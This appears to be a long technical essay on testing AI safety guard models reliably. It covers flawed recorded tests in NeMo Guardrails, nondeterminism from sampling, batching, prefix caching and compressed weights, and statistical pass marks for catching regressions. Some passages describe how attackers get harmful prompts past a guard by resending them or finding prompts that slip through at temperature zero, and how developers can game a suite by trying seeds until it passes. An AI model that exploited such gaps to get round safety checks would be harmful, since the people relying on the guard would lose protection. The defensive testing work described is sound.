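A wrong output can also become the reference on the first recording. Pouyanpi (2026), in *test(recorded): add rails library coverage (5/5)*, added recorded tests for the built-in guards of NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open-source guard library, and two of them had this fault. In one, the code for streamed answers sent the safety model a raw data structure wrapped around the user's message "hello", instead of the message alone, and the test still passed. An automated reviewer found the malformed prompt by comparing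 the recording with that of the equivalent test without streaming, and Pouyanpi fixed the code. The reviewer attributed the passing test to a key that ignores the prompt, but the test setup includes a body matcher, and a faulty request matches its own recording even under the strictest key.

In the other test, the code crashed after the fact-checking call, suppressed the error and returned a generic refusal. The test stored that refusal as the expected block, so fixing the crash would have made the test fail.

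A team can reduce this risk by writing the correct verdict for each case in a separate file that the re-recording script can't change. In the phishing example, the June re-recording would return 0.31, the pipeline would allow the request, and the test would fail because the label is "block". The test would pass if it used the latest recording as its expected result.

Comparing only verdicts doesn't reveal a gradual decline in scores. Suppose a request's phishing score falls from 0.93 to 0.81, 0.68 and 0.55 over three re-recordings. The verdict is "block" each time, and each drop looks small enough to approve. Comparing each new score with the oldest accepted recording, as well as the latest, would show the total fall of 0.38 while the guard still blocks the request.

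## Fixing the seed and making inference deterministic

A replayed test is repeatable because it never calls the guard model again. A team can instead keep calling the live model and remove the causes of its variation, so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. The best-known method is to fix the seed of the random number generator, but this removes only one cause.

### Sampling, temperature and seeds

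A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The server divides each logit by a setting called the temperature, *T*, converts the results into probabilities, and picks a token. The temperature controls how random the pick is. For a label guard with two possible answers, the probability of picking "unsafe" therefore follows the earlier formula for p(unsafe), with z_safe and z_unsafe each divided by *T*.

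If the probability of "unsafe" is 70% at temperature 1 for some harmful prompt, the guard misses that prompt in 30% of runs. The miss rate falls to about 16% at temperature 0.5 and 1.4% at 0.2. At temperature zero the server always picks the most probable token, so the guard always blocks the prompt. If the probability at temperature 1 is instead 45%, the guard blocks the prompt in 45% of runs at that temperature but in none at temperature zero.

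Above temperature zero, the server uses a random number generator to pick tokens, and the generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal write the model's output as *Y = D(P, R)*, where *P* is the probabilities the model computes, *R* is the state of the random number generator, and *D* is the rule for picking tokens. Setting the seed fixes *R*, but anything that changes *P* can still change the output.

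The server also has to generate random numbers separately for each request. If all requests shared one generator, the numbers each request got would depend on what other requests the server was handling. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, the open-source server SGLang avoids this by accepting a seed with each request and deriving the random numbers from it.

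A score guard that computes p(unsafe) directly from the logits of the first token does no sampling, so a seed has no effect on it, but its score can still change between runs.

### Rounding and server load

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example that anyone can try in Python:

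```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20    # gives 0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)    # gives 0.1
```

Here `1e20` is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. On the first line, 0.1 disappears because it is too small to register next to such a large number. In the same post, adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gives 102 different sums.

Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which a model's calculations are added up changes with the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. Engineers often blame the graphics chip instead, because it runs many calculations at once and might add up the results in whatever order they finish. But when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip, every result was identical to the last bit.

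*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. In a batch of one, the routine splits the sum between two processor cores to keep both busy, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four, each core has enough to do without splitting, so it adds the numbers in order, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in their last digits. A guard's score can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment, even though no text passes between users.

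A server is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in a language model that add up long lists of numbers, so that each adds them in the same order for every batch size.

To measure the effect, it sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. This produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With the rewritten operations, all 1,000 responses were the same.

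A single different token usually changes everything after it, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two runs typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs of answers had almost no tokens in common at the same positions.

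### Cached prefixes and compressed weights

Requests to a guard usually begin with the same long policy text. Most servers save the intermediate results for a shared beginning and reuse them, which is called prefix caching. In a guard like Uber's, the intermediate results for most of each prompt could come from a cache.

Reusing cached results can also change the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of an attention routine that works in blocks of 32 tokens. If 80 tokens are in the cache and 48 are new, the routine needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens fill exactly four blocks, so the routine groups the sums differently.

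*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested small open models on 80 multi-step tasks that required calling software tools. The tests ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed and one request at a time, so neither sampling nor batch size could vary. With prefix caching off, repeated runs matched on all 277,280 tokens.

One model was then run with the cache on and off at four levels of compression. The runs diverged in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights, 59.5% with 8-bit, 82.5% with 4-bit and 77.1% with 3-bit. Each task involved about ten requests, and one early difference could change all the later ones, so these rates are much higher than a team should expect for single guard calls.

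A test on school mathematics problems is closer to what a guard does, because each problem needs only one request. With 4-bit weights, caching changed the text of the answer on 45.4% of 500 problems, but changed whether the answer was correct on only 12. Nine became correct and three became incorrect, which is too few changes to show any effect on accuracy. With 16-bit weights, caching changed the text on 3.5% of 200 problems.

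Compression could have this effect by producing more near-ties between the two most probable tokens, or by making the rounding differences larger. Near-ties were only about 1.2 times as common with 3-bit weights as with 16-bit ones, but caching changed the gap between the top two logits by 4.9 times as much. When the researchers converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format and ran them with the 16-bit routines, the share of tasks that diverged fell to 33.4%. The main cause was therefore the arithmetic used for compressed weights rather than the weights themselves. They tested compression only in llama.cpp, and other serving programs may behave differently.

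The main difficulty for a test team is that the cache keeps data from earlier requests. When the researchers restored the cache to the same state before each run, the cached results repeated exactly. But llama.cpp has a second cache, on by default, that stores whole conversations. Two consecutive runs of the same workload differed in 31 of 80 tasks with this second cache on, and in one task with it off. The command for erasing the cache also reported success while leaving the contents in place. The researchers noticed this because llama.cpp reports how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache, and a test can check the same number.

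### Hardware and precision

Moving a model to different hardware also changes the rounding. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the number and type of GPUs and the batch size while keeping the temperature at zero. The accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. They found that calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones made the output almost perfectly repeatable, because smaller rounding errors rarely change which token scores highest. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits to save memory and doing the arithmetic in 32.

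The table shows which of these causes a fixed seed removes. The last two rows list changes outside the calculation that teams can easily mistake for randomness.

| Cause of variation | Does a fixed seed remove it? | What does remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Yes, if the server ties the random numbers to the request | Temperature zero also works |
| Batch size | No | Batch-invariant operations, or batches of a fixed size |
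| Cached prefixes | No | Turning prefix caching off, or starting each run from the same cache state |
| Hardware and number format | No | The same chip type, number of chips, software version and number format |
| Dates, random IDs or retrieved documents in the prompt | No | Storing the full prompt and sending it again |
| An update by the provider | No | Running a private copy of the model |

A team that uses a hosted guard controls little of this. OpenAI accepts a seed and returns a code that helps customers notice changes to its systems, but it promises only "mostly consistent" output, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out. The rest of the list requires a guard that the team runs on its own servers.

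### How close to the threshold is too close

Suppose a harmful prompt scores 0.503 with the example guard, which blocks at 0.5 or above. The logit of "unsafe" is then higher than the logit of "safe" by ln(0.503 / 0.497), or 0.012. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, caching changed the gap between the top two logits by a median of 0.028 with 16-bit weights, 0.10 with 8-bit and 0.16 with 4-bit. If caching lowers the "unsafe" logit by 0.028 relative to "safe", the score falls from 0.503 to 0.496, and the pipeline passes the prompt although nobody changed the model, the policy or the prompt.

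If a guard's logits moved by the same amounts, a typical rounding difference could flip any score between 0.493 and 0.507 with 16-bit weights, between 0.475 and 0.525 with 8-bit, and between 0.46 and 0.54 with 4-bit. In the earlier threshold example, 30 of the 2,400 test cases scored between 0.5 and 0.6. If those scores were evenly spread, about two of the cases could flip at 16 bits and twelve at 4 bits. These figures are rough because they come from general models calling tools, and a team would have to measure its own guard. But they suggest that rounding matters only for borderline cases. A prompt that scores 0.93 has a logit gap of 2.6, far more than a typical rounding difference.

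A guard that reasons before giving its verdict has more chances to produce different output between runs. If each token has a one in a thousand chance of differing from the previous run, a guard that outputs a single token would give a different answer in 0.1% of runs, while one that first writes 300 tokens of reasoning would write something different in about 26%. The verdict often stays the same even when the reasoning changes. On the mathematics problems with 4-bit weights, correctness changed in only about one in twenty of the texts that changed. A reasoning guard can therefore produce different explanations on almost every run and still have fairly stable verdicts, so a test should compare the verdicts and ignore the wording.

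### What determinism costs

Batch-invariant operations are slower because they can't use the fastest method for each batch size. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from an 8-billion-parameter model. The standard server took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention routine took 42, which is 62% longer than the standard server. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown for SGLang to 34%, and recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

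The slowdown can be larger on a busy server. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large offline jobs. With requests arriving at 12 per second, the median time to finish one rose from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds, a delay that users would notice if the guard had to finish before they saw an answer. In another test, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower operations and the rate fell to 415. Mixing a few regression tests into production traffic would therefore slow responses to customers.

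LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, avoids this by checking the output afterwards:

- The server generates tokens in the normal, fast way.
- Every few dozen tokens, it recalculates the latest ones in a batch of fixed size, which always uses the same order of addition.
- It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recalculated one, and continues from there.

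LLM-42 checks only the requests marked as deterministic. In the test with 11 requests, it produced 911 tokens per second, 2% below the normal rate. When every request needed a deterministic answer, it regenerated at most 11% of the tokens.

CoRun, the system from Zhao and colleagues, uses fixed batch sizes. It processes each prompt alone, then generates answers in batches of exactly 256, filling unused places with dummy tokens. In tests on three large models, it handled 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant operations. The dummy tokens waste computation when the server has few requests. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant version once the fixed batch had more than 64 places. Zhao and colleagues prove that the output can't depend on other requests as long as the hardware, software version and number format stay the same. They tested this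 in practice on only 32 prompts per model, with up to eight tokens per answer.

A guard that outputs only one token, such as Uber's, doesn't need checks on later tokens or padding in later batches. LLM-42 and CoRun both take the first output token from the step that reads the prompt, and they make this step repeatable by not mixing prompts in a batch.

A regression suite can also do without special operations. In the caching study, standard software reproduced every token when it handled one request at a time with prefix caching off. If a guard call takes half a second, running the example guard's 2,400 test cases this way on a private server would take 20 minutes. That is slow for a test after every edit but acceptable for a nightly one.

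### What exact repetition is good for

Deterministic inference is most clearly useful for finding the change that caused a fault. Suppose the guard used to block a certain harmful prompt every time, and one of the last 64 changes made it miss the prompt in half of all runs. A developer can find the change in six tests by bisection, which means testing the version in the middle, keeping the half that must contain the fault, and repeating. But a faulty version still blocks the prompt half the time, and when it does, the search goes in the wrong direction. The chance that all six tests point the right way is 0.75⁶, or about 18%. If the guard is deterministic and the developer has a seed on which the latest version misses the prompt, six tests find the fault every time, provided the other changes didn't alter what the model reads.

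Exact repetition also lets developers compare two builds down to the last digit. Suppose a developer reorganises the code that assembles the guard's prompt without meaning to change the prompt itself. On a deterministic server, all 2,400 scores should match exactly. A stray space in the prompt will change many scores slightly, revealing the mistake even if every verdict stays the same. On an ordinary server, random variation in the scores would hide it.

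This comparison only works for changes that should not affect the arithmetic. A new chip or a new version of a low-level library can change the last digits of every score without making the guard worse. The team then has to look again at the verdicts and the size of the score differences.

Gond and colleagues list safety audits as another use for deterministic inference. A log already records the guard's verdict. With the stored prompt, seed, weights and software versions, an auditor can also rerun the decision with one thing changed, such as a sentence of the policy, to see whether it was responsible for the verdict.

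### The dispute over testing on one seed

Developers of machine-learning software were arguing about fixing seeds before guard models were common. A test is flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same code. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) summarises a study by Dutta and colleagues, who examined 75 bug reports and code changes linked to flaky tests in machine-learning and probabilistic software. The causes included algorithms that are random by design, misuse of libraries, and hardware. Some tests were flaky because nobody had set the seed, or because two libraries in the same test used different seeds. Dutta and colleagues also built a tool to detect flaky tests, and it found 11 new ones in 20 projects.

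Two remedies were setting the seed and accepting a wider range of results. FLEX, a later tool from the same group cited in *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026), takes the second approach and repairs flaky tests by updating the limits in their assertions. Thinking Machines Lab objects to loosening limits as a habit. In its view, engineers who raise the tolerance on a failing test because models are "probabilistic" anyway may be covering up a real bug and should find the cause of the difference instead.

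Joshi and colleagues take the opposite position in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They argue that a language model is a probability distribution over answers, and that a test which looks at only one answer hides the rest. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability *q*, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *k* independent tries is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If *q* is 1%, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 16 tries is about 15%. A test at temperature zero would show no risk if the most probable answer were safe. The same formula applies to the earlier example of an attacker who sends each prompt three times, where *q* is the guard's chance of missing a prompt.

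The formula is correct for a system that samples. If the production guard runs at temperature zero, an attacker who sends the same prompt 16 times will usually get the same verdict each time, except where rounding can change the verdict. Testing such a guard at temperature 1 would measure a risk that its users don't face. However, as Joshi and colleagues also mention, once an attacker finds a prompt that gets past a guard at temperature zero, that prompt keeps working.

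The paper's numbers are weaker evidence than its formula. In one table, DeepSeek-R1-Distill gives harmful answers to 3% of attack prompts at temperature zero, and to 28% when the attacker gets eight random tries. The caption describes these results as coming from simulations. The comparison also changes both the sampling and the number of tries. If each random try had a 4% chance of producing a harmful answer, whatever the prompt, eight tries would reach 28%, even though a single try would be almost as safe as the test at temperature zero. Most of the gap could therefore come from the extra tries.

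Joshi and colleagues list regression testing, continuous integration and forensic analysis among the cases where exact repetition is essential, even though their subtitle says that deterministic inference "kills". They object to using a single deterministic run as a measure of safety. They are right about this for any guard that samples in production, because a fixed seed reproduces only a single draw, just as a recording does.

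If such a guard misses a harmful prompt on 30% of seeds, a test with seed 42 may pass on every run while the production guard, which uses other seeds, keeps missing the prompt. Developers can make this worse by trying seeds until the suite passes. If a suite contains ten such prompts, a random seed passes all ten only 2.8% of the time, but a developer who tries 50 seeds has a 76% chance of finding one that passes.

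Fixed seeds can also cause false test failures, because a seed makes a test repeatable only while the input stays identical. If someone corrects a comma in the policy text, all the probabilities shift slightly, and a reasoning guard may generate different reasoning with the same seed and fail the test, even though the edit was harmless.

### Using many seeds

The two positions are compatible if the team fixes a list of seeds instead of one. It could run each case with seeds 1 to 20 on a deterministic server. The prompt with the 30% miss rate would fail on about six seeds, the same ones every time, so a developer could reproduce any failure exactly. The chance that all 20 seeds pass is below 0.1%. Joshi and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with fixed seeds and a fixed number of samples per prompt. For the example guard, 20 seeds mean 48,000 calls instead of 2,400, so a team may again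 prefer to run multiple seeds only on borderline cases.

Using a different seed for each case also matters. In Zhao and colleagues' description of CoRun, the random number depends only on the seed and the token's position in the answer. If a test suite sends seed 42 with every prompt to a one-token guard, every verdict uses the same random number. Suppose that number is 0.2 and the guard answers "unsafe" whenever the number is below p(unsafe). The guard's probability of answering "unsafe" could fall from 99% to 30% on every harmful prompt, and the suite would still pass. With a separate seed for each case, about 70 out of 100 harmful prompts would fail.

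Testing with many seeds covers only the variation from random sampling. A deterministic test server may run different low-level routines from the production server, so the test may miss a faulty routine in production. LLM-42 and CoRun reduce this gap because they keep most of the standard routines, but neither reproduces a busy server with a full cache. To find out how much load and caching affect the verdicts, a team has to send the same prompts repeatedly to a server with production settings, at quiet and busy times, and count how often the verdicts change.

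## Setting a statistical pass mark

The guard's noise floor is the share of verdicts that change between identical runs. A team needs this number before setting a pass mark, because that share of verdicts will differ between tests even if the guard has not changed.

### Measuring the noise floor

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) measured how often five language models acting as safety judges gave different answers to the same prompt. Each judge read a written policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers sent every prompt three times at temperature zero and counted how many of the three possible pairs of answers disagreed. If a judge answers safe, safe, unsafe, two of the three pairs disagree.

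| Judge | Cases | Pairs of answers that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 245 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 200 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 6.8% |

The noise floor varied about tenfold across models and was among the highest for GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale model. Running each prompt six times instead of three changed the rates by at most 0.4 points, so three runs are enough for an average. Ordinary traffic may produce fewer flips, because Weng and colleagues drew half their cases from one of the two benchmarks from those that human labellers found ambiguous, which make up only about 10% of that benchmark.

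They then reworded the policy, and three human annotators confirmed that its meaning hadn't changed. GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku about 4%. But after subtracting the noise floor, the rewording accounts for changes to 1.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, too few to distinguish from chance, and 3.6% of Claude Haiku's.

A team also has to decide in advance how to count answers the parser can't read. Gemini returned malformed answers for 153 of 735 reworded prompts. Excluding them gives an effect of 7.6% above the noise floor, while counting each as a flip gives 26.6%.

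*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured flips in a longer chain, in which one model answers an attack prompt and a second model judges whether the answer is harmful. In two sets of 100 answers whose text was identical across runs, the judge changed 3 verdicts in one set and 7 in the other. When both models ran again, up to 28 of 100 verdicts changed. In that worst case, the share of successful attacks moved by only two percentage points because the flips in each direction almost cancelled out. A stable total is therefore weak evidence that individual verdicts stayed the same.

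WildGuard, an open guard model in the same study, looks steadier. Across two separate rounds of data collection, it blocked the same number of prompts out of 100 in seven of eight settings, and one fewer in the eighth. But these are also totals, so some flips could have cancelled out. Neither study counted flips case by case in a production guard, so a team has to measure them in its own.

Repeats within one session can underestimate the noise. Zhang and colleagues repeated 18 test conditions on different days, and the attack success rate differed between days by up to 10 points, with a median of 2. Some of that difference may come from real changes in the hosted models. A team can keep day-to-day differences out of a comparison by alternating between the old and new versions in the same session.

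### Why "19 out of 20" is a poor pass mark

Once a team accepts that exact assertions fail at random, the obvious replacement is a fraction, such as requiring the guard to block 19 of 20 harmful prompts. Suppose the guard blocks each prompt with probability *p*, independently of the others. It passes with probability

p²⁰ + 20 · p¹⁹ · (1 − p).

With a pass mark of 19 out of 20, a guard that catches exactly 95% of attacks fails the test in about 26% of runs. A guard whose catch rate has fallen to 85%, and so misses three times as many attacks, still passes in about 18% of runs. Moving the mark to 18 or 20 lowers one of these error rates but raises the other, because 20 cases are too few to distinguish the two guards reliably.

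A pass mark should specify how often it fails a guard that is good enough and how often it passes one that isn't. The simplest pass mark allows no misses. With that rule, 59 cases are enough to show a catch rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, because a guard with a 95% catch rate would catch all 59 only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). Showing a catch rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 cases.

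Good guards often fail a test that allows no misses in 59 attacks. A guard that catches 99% of attacks has a 45% chance of missing at least one. A test that allows up to three misses in 153 attacks shows the same minimum catch rate of 95% with the same confidence, and the 99% guard passes it 93% of the time.

These figures hold only if the test cases are independent. If a team rewords one attack 59 times, a guard that recognises the attack will probably block every version, and the team will learn little about whether it would block other attacks.

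Bhardwaj's tool AgentAssay bases its verdict on a 95% confidence interval around the measured rate. It returns a pass if the whole interval lies above the required rate, a fail if the whole interval lies below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With a required rate of 85%, 90 successes in 100 trials are inconclusive, while 180 in 200 are a pass. The example guard's result of 380 out of 400 gives an interval from 92.4% to 96.7%, so it would be a pass at a required rate of 92% and inconclusive at 93%.

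An inconclusive result should trigger more test cases. If the release pipeline counts it as a pass, the smallest test suites become the easiest to pass.

### How many cases a comparison needs

A regression test asks whether the new version is worse than the old one, which takes more data than a single measurement. For two versions tested on separate sets of cases, Bhardwaj gives the standard formula for the number of cases per version:

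n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here *p₁* is the old catch rate and *p₂* is the lower rate the team wants to detect. From the normal distribution, z_α is 1.645 for a 5% chance of failing an unchanged guard, and z_β is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's power). Detecting a fall from 95% to 92% then takes 6.18 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 830 cases per version.

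If the team knows the old rate precisely, for instance from many thousands of earlier cases, only the new version adds uncertainty, and about 380 cases are enough. The table gives rounded numbers for other falls at the same error rates.

| Fall in the catch rate | Cases, if the old rate is known | Cases per version, if the team measures both |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 150 | 340 |
| 95% to 92% | 380 | 830 |
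| 95% to 94% | 3,120 | 6,420 |
| 99% to 98% | 790 | 1,820 |

With 400 harmful prompts and a known rate of 95%, the pass mark would be 27 misses or fewer. A guard still at 95% would fail slightly less than 5% of the time, and a guard at 92% would fail about 79% of the time. The compressed guard from the first section, with its 28 misses, would fail by one miss.

False alarms need a separate pass mark, since a guard can meet any catch-rate target by blocking everything. In live traffic, a rise in the false alarm rate from 2% to 3% would block about 10,000 more customer requests per million harmless ones. Detecting that rise takes about 1,400 harmless prompts if the old version's rate is already known, and about 3,000 per version if both rates must be estimated. The example guard's 2,000 harmless prompts are enough for the first comparison but too few for the second.

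### Testing both versions on the same cases

A team may need far fewer test cases if it runs both versions on the same prompts. Most prompts get the same verdict from both, so they don't show which version is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the prompts on which the versions disagree.

Suppose that among 1,000 harmful prompts, the new version misses 12 that the old one caught and catches 3 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that missed any of these 15 prompts. The chance that the new version would miss 12 or more of them is then the chance of 12 or more heads in 15 coin tosses, which is 576/32,768, or about 0.018. That is strong evidence of a regression, although the catch rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points. If a team had measured the same rates, say 95.0% and 94.1%, on two separate sets of 1,000 prompts, the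 corresponding probability would be about 0.19, and few people would have suspected a regression.

Random flips don't bias this test, because between two equally good versions they are as likely to go one way as the other, but they make it less able to detect a real fall. If they added 15 prompts on each side, the counts would be 27 and 18, and the probability would rise from 0.018 to about 0.12 for the same fall of 0.9 points.

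Many teams build their regression suite only from prompts that the guard blocked when they first tried them. This gives the old version a perfect score by construction, so every random flip counts against the new one. With a noise floor of 2%, two runs of an unchanged guard on 1,000 prompts would typically show about 10 newly missed and 10 newly caught. If the team had removed every prompt missed in the first run, it would see about 10 newly missed and none newly caught. The probability of that result under the test would be about 0.001, and the team would look for a regression that doesn't exist. Teams can avoid this by choosing prompts by their label, regardless of what the guard did with them, and running the old version again alongside the new one.

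Zhang and colleagues used McNemar's test throughout, with 100 prompts in nearly every condition. When they first grouped repeated runs by their recorded settings, some conditions seemed to drift by 43 to 51 points because the grouped runs differed in a system message stored elsewhere, or in whether the attack text appeared only in an image. A regression test should check that both versions received the same full input before it compares verdicts.

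### More cases or more runs

A team that can make 2,000 calls can run 2,000 prompts once each or 400 prompts five times each. With the second option, people have to label only 400 prompts, but the result is less precise. The loss of precision depends on where the variation comes from.

Some prompts are harder than others, and this variation between cases remains however often the team repeats them. Variation between runs of the same prompt shrinks with repetition. Statisticians describe the balance with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between cases. Running *n* cases *r* times each is worth

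n × r / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

separate cases. If ρ is 0, every repeat is as good as a new case. If ρ is 1, repeats add nothing.

A team can calculate ρ from the noise floor *f* and the average catch rate *p*:

ρ = 1 − f / (2p(1 − p)).

For the example guard, 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 is 0.095. With a noise floor of 1%, ρ is about 0.89, and five runs of 400 prompts give an effective sample size of only about 437. Unlimited runs would raise that only to about 447. With a noise floor of 5%, ρ falls to 0.47 and the effective sample size of the five runs rises to about 690. Running 2,000 different prompts once each would give a larger effective sample in both cases, by a factor of nearly five in the first and about three in the second.

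Agents vary more from run to run, so repeats help more. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran AI agents repeatedly on 20 tasks in simulated business software and compared the database before and after each run to see whether the agent had done damage. Across 100 combinations of model and task, ρ was 0.21, so most of the variation was between runs. ClawsBench, an earlier agent benchmark, reported 0.48, but Khurdi cautions that the two numbers measure different kinds of outcome. With ρ at 0.21, running 400 tasks five times each would give about as much information as running nearly 1,100 tasks once.

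Repeats are also the only way to find prompts that the guard blocks half the time. They help in paired comparisons too, because differences in prompt difficulty largely cancel out there, leaving random flips as a larger share of the noise.

Whatever the mix of cases and repeat runs, the analysis has to treat the case as the unit. At a noise floor of 1%, counting 2,000 verdicts on 400 prompts as 2,000 independent results would make the confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be. Weng and colleagues avoid this with a bootstrap. They draw cases at random from the test set, with replacement, keep all the runs of each drawn case together, and recalculate the result. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how much the result would vary with a different set of cases.

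### Stopping early

If a new version misses the first ten prompts, the team doesn't need to run the other 390. But the team can't apply an ordinary statistical test after every prompt and stop the first time the version fails, because each repeated test adds another chance of a false failure. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with a sequential test, which AgentAssay uses.

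The team chooses an acceptable catch rate *p₀* and an unacceptable one *p₁*. After *c* catches and *m* misses, the score is

S = m · ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) + c · ln(p₁ / p₀).

*S* is the logarithm of how much more likely the results are under the unacceptable rate than under the acceptable one. The test fails the guard when *S* reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and passes it when *S* falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the chance of failing a guard at the acceptable rate, and β is the chance of passing one at the unacceptable rate.

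To test a 95% catch rate against 90%, with α at 5% and β at 10%, each miss adds 0.693 to the score and each catch subtracts 0.054. The guard fails if the score reaches +2.89 and passes if it reaches −2.25. From the start of a run, five misses in a row are enough to fail it, and 42 catches in a row are enough to pass it. It takes about 13 catches to offset one miss. In the following run, the guard misses cases 8 and 30.

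| Case | Misses so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 8 | 1 | +0.31 |
| 29 | 1 | −0.82 |
| 30 | 2 | −0.13 |
| 70 | 2 | −2.29, so the guard passes |

By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 120 cases on average for a guard at 95%, and about 115 for one at 90%. A test with a fixed number of cases and the same error rates needs about 220. Guards between the two rates can take more cases, so a team should also set a maximum number.

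The cases have to come in random order. If the file starts with the hardest attacks, a healthy guard may miss five in a row and fail before it reaches an ordinary prompt. A pass after 42 catches means only that the evidence favours a 95% catch rate over 90% strongly enough for the chosen error rates. Showing that the guard catches 95% of attacks would take 59 cases without a miss.

### "No worse than" as the standard

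Most comparisons end with a statement such as "we found no significant drop", which may mean that the guard is fine or that the test was too small to detect a drop. With 50 cases per version, the usual comparison misses a fall from 95% to 85% about half the time. Smaller tests miss more drops, so a team under pressure to release can improve its chances of passing by testing less.

A non-inferiority test, which researchers often use to compare a new drug with an established one, puts the burden of proof on the new version. The team first states a margin, the largest loss it would accept. The new version passes only if the confidence interval for the change rules out a loss larger than the margin. A small test leaves a wide interval, so the new version fails.

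Suppose the non-inferiority margin is two points. On 100 prompts, a new version misses 5 that the old version caught and catches 3 that the old version missed. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.36, so the drop is not statistically significant. But at 95% confidence the true loss could be as large as 6.6 points, which exceeds the margin, so the version fails the non-inferiority test.

The second result is the earlier one, with 12 newly missed and 3 newly caught among 1,000. The drop is significant, but the loss is at most about 1.5 points at the same confidence, so this version passes even though it is almost certainly worse than the old one. Whether it should pass depends on the margin, and the team has to decide openly how much harm is acceptable when setting it. For the example guard, a two-point margin allows 20 more misses in a million requests that contain 1,000 attacks. If that is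 too many, the margin should be smaller, and the test will need more cases. If the two versions are tested on separate sets of cases and both truly catch 95% of attacks, the test needs about 650 cases per version for a three-point margin, 1,470 for two points, and 5,900 for one point.

A non-inferiority test is the better default for a safety component, because releasing a bad update exposes users until somebody notices, whereas holding back a good one wastes some time and money. This kind of test also removes the incentive to test less.

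### What AgentAssay adds, and what its results show

AgentAssay lies between the two approaches. When it compares versions, it returns a fail if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the team has chosen. It returns a pass only if the drop is not significant and the test had enough power to find one. Any other result is inconclusive, so a suite with 50 cases can't pass just because it is too small to detect a drop.

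However, the rule for a fail catches real losses less often than Bhardwaj's power theorem implies. Suppose the minimum drop for a fail is three points and the guard has really lost exactly three. The measured drop will fall below three points about half the time by chance, and the tool then can't return a fail even if the drop is statistically significant. With 830 cases per version, the chance of a fail would be about 50% instead of the 80% the theorem implies. A team can correct this by setting the minimum well below the loss it wants to catch.

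Bhardwaj tested the system on agents for online shopping, customer support and programming, using five language models and 7,605 trials that cost $227 in total. In the main comparison, the sequential test stopped after 22 trials, 78% fewer than the fixed 100. But every agent succeeded in every trial, so the test always passed after the minimum number of trials. Testing a guard that misses 5% of attacks would take more cases, so the reduction would be smaller.

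The system also describes each run with a behavioural fingerprint, a set of 14 numbers covering things such as which tools the agent called, how many steps it took and what it cost. A statistical test then compares the fingerprints of two versions. Bhardwaj reports that this method detected changes with 86% power, compared with 0% for pass/fail tests.

That contrast is weak evidence of how well the tests detect regressions. The success rate stayed at 100%, so tests of success had no change to detect. Bhardwaj had not yet planted any known regressions, and a fingerprint test that reacts to harmless changes would also score well on this measure. The paper also reports power inconsistently, as 86% in the results table and 79% elsewhere. A reported saving of 100% comes from analysing stored runs, which Bhardwaj acknowledges can't show how a new version behaves.

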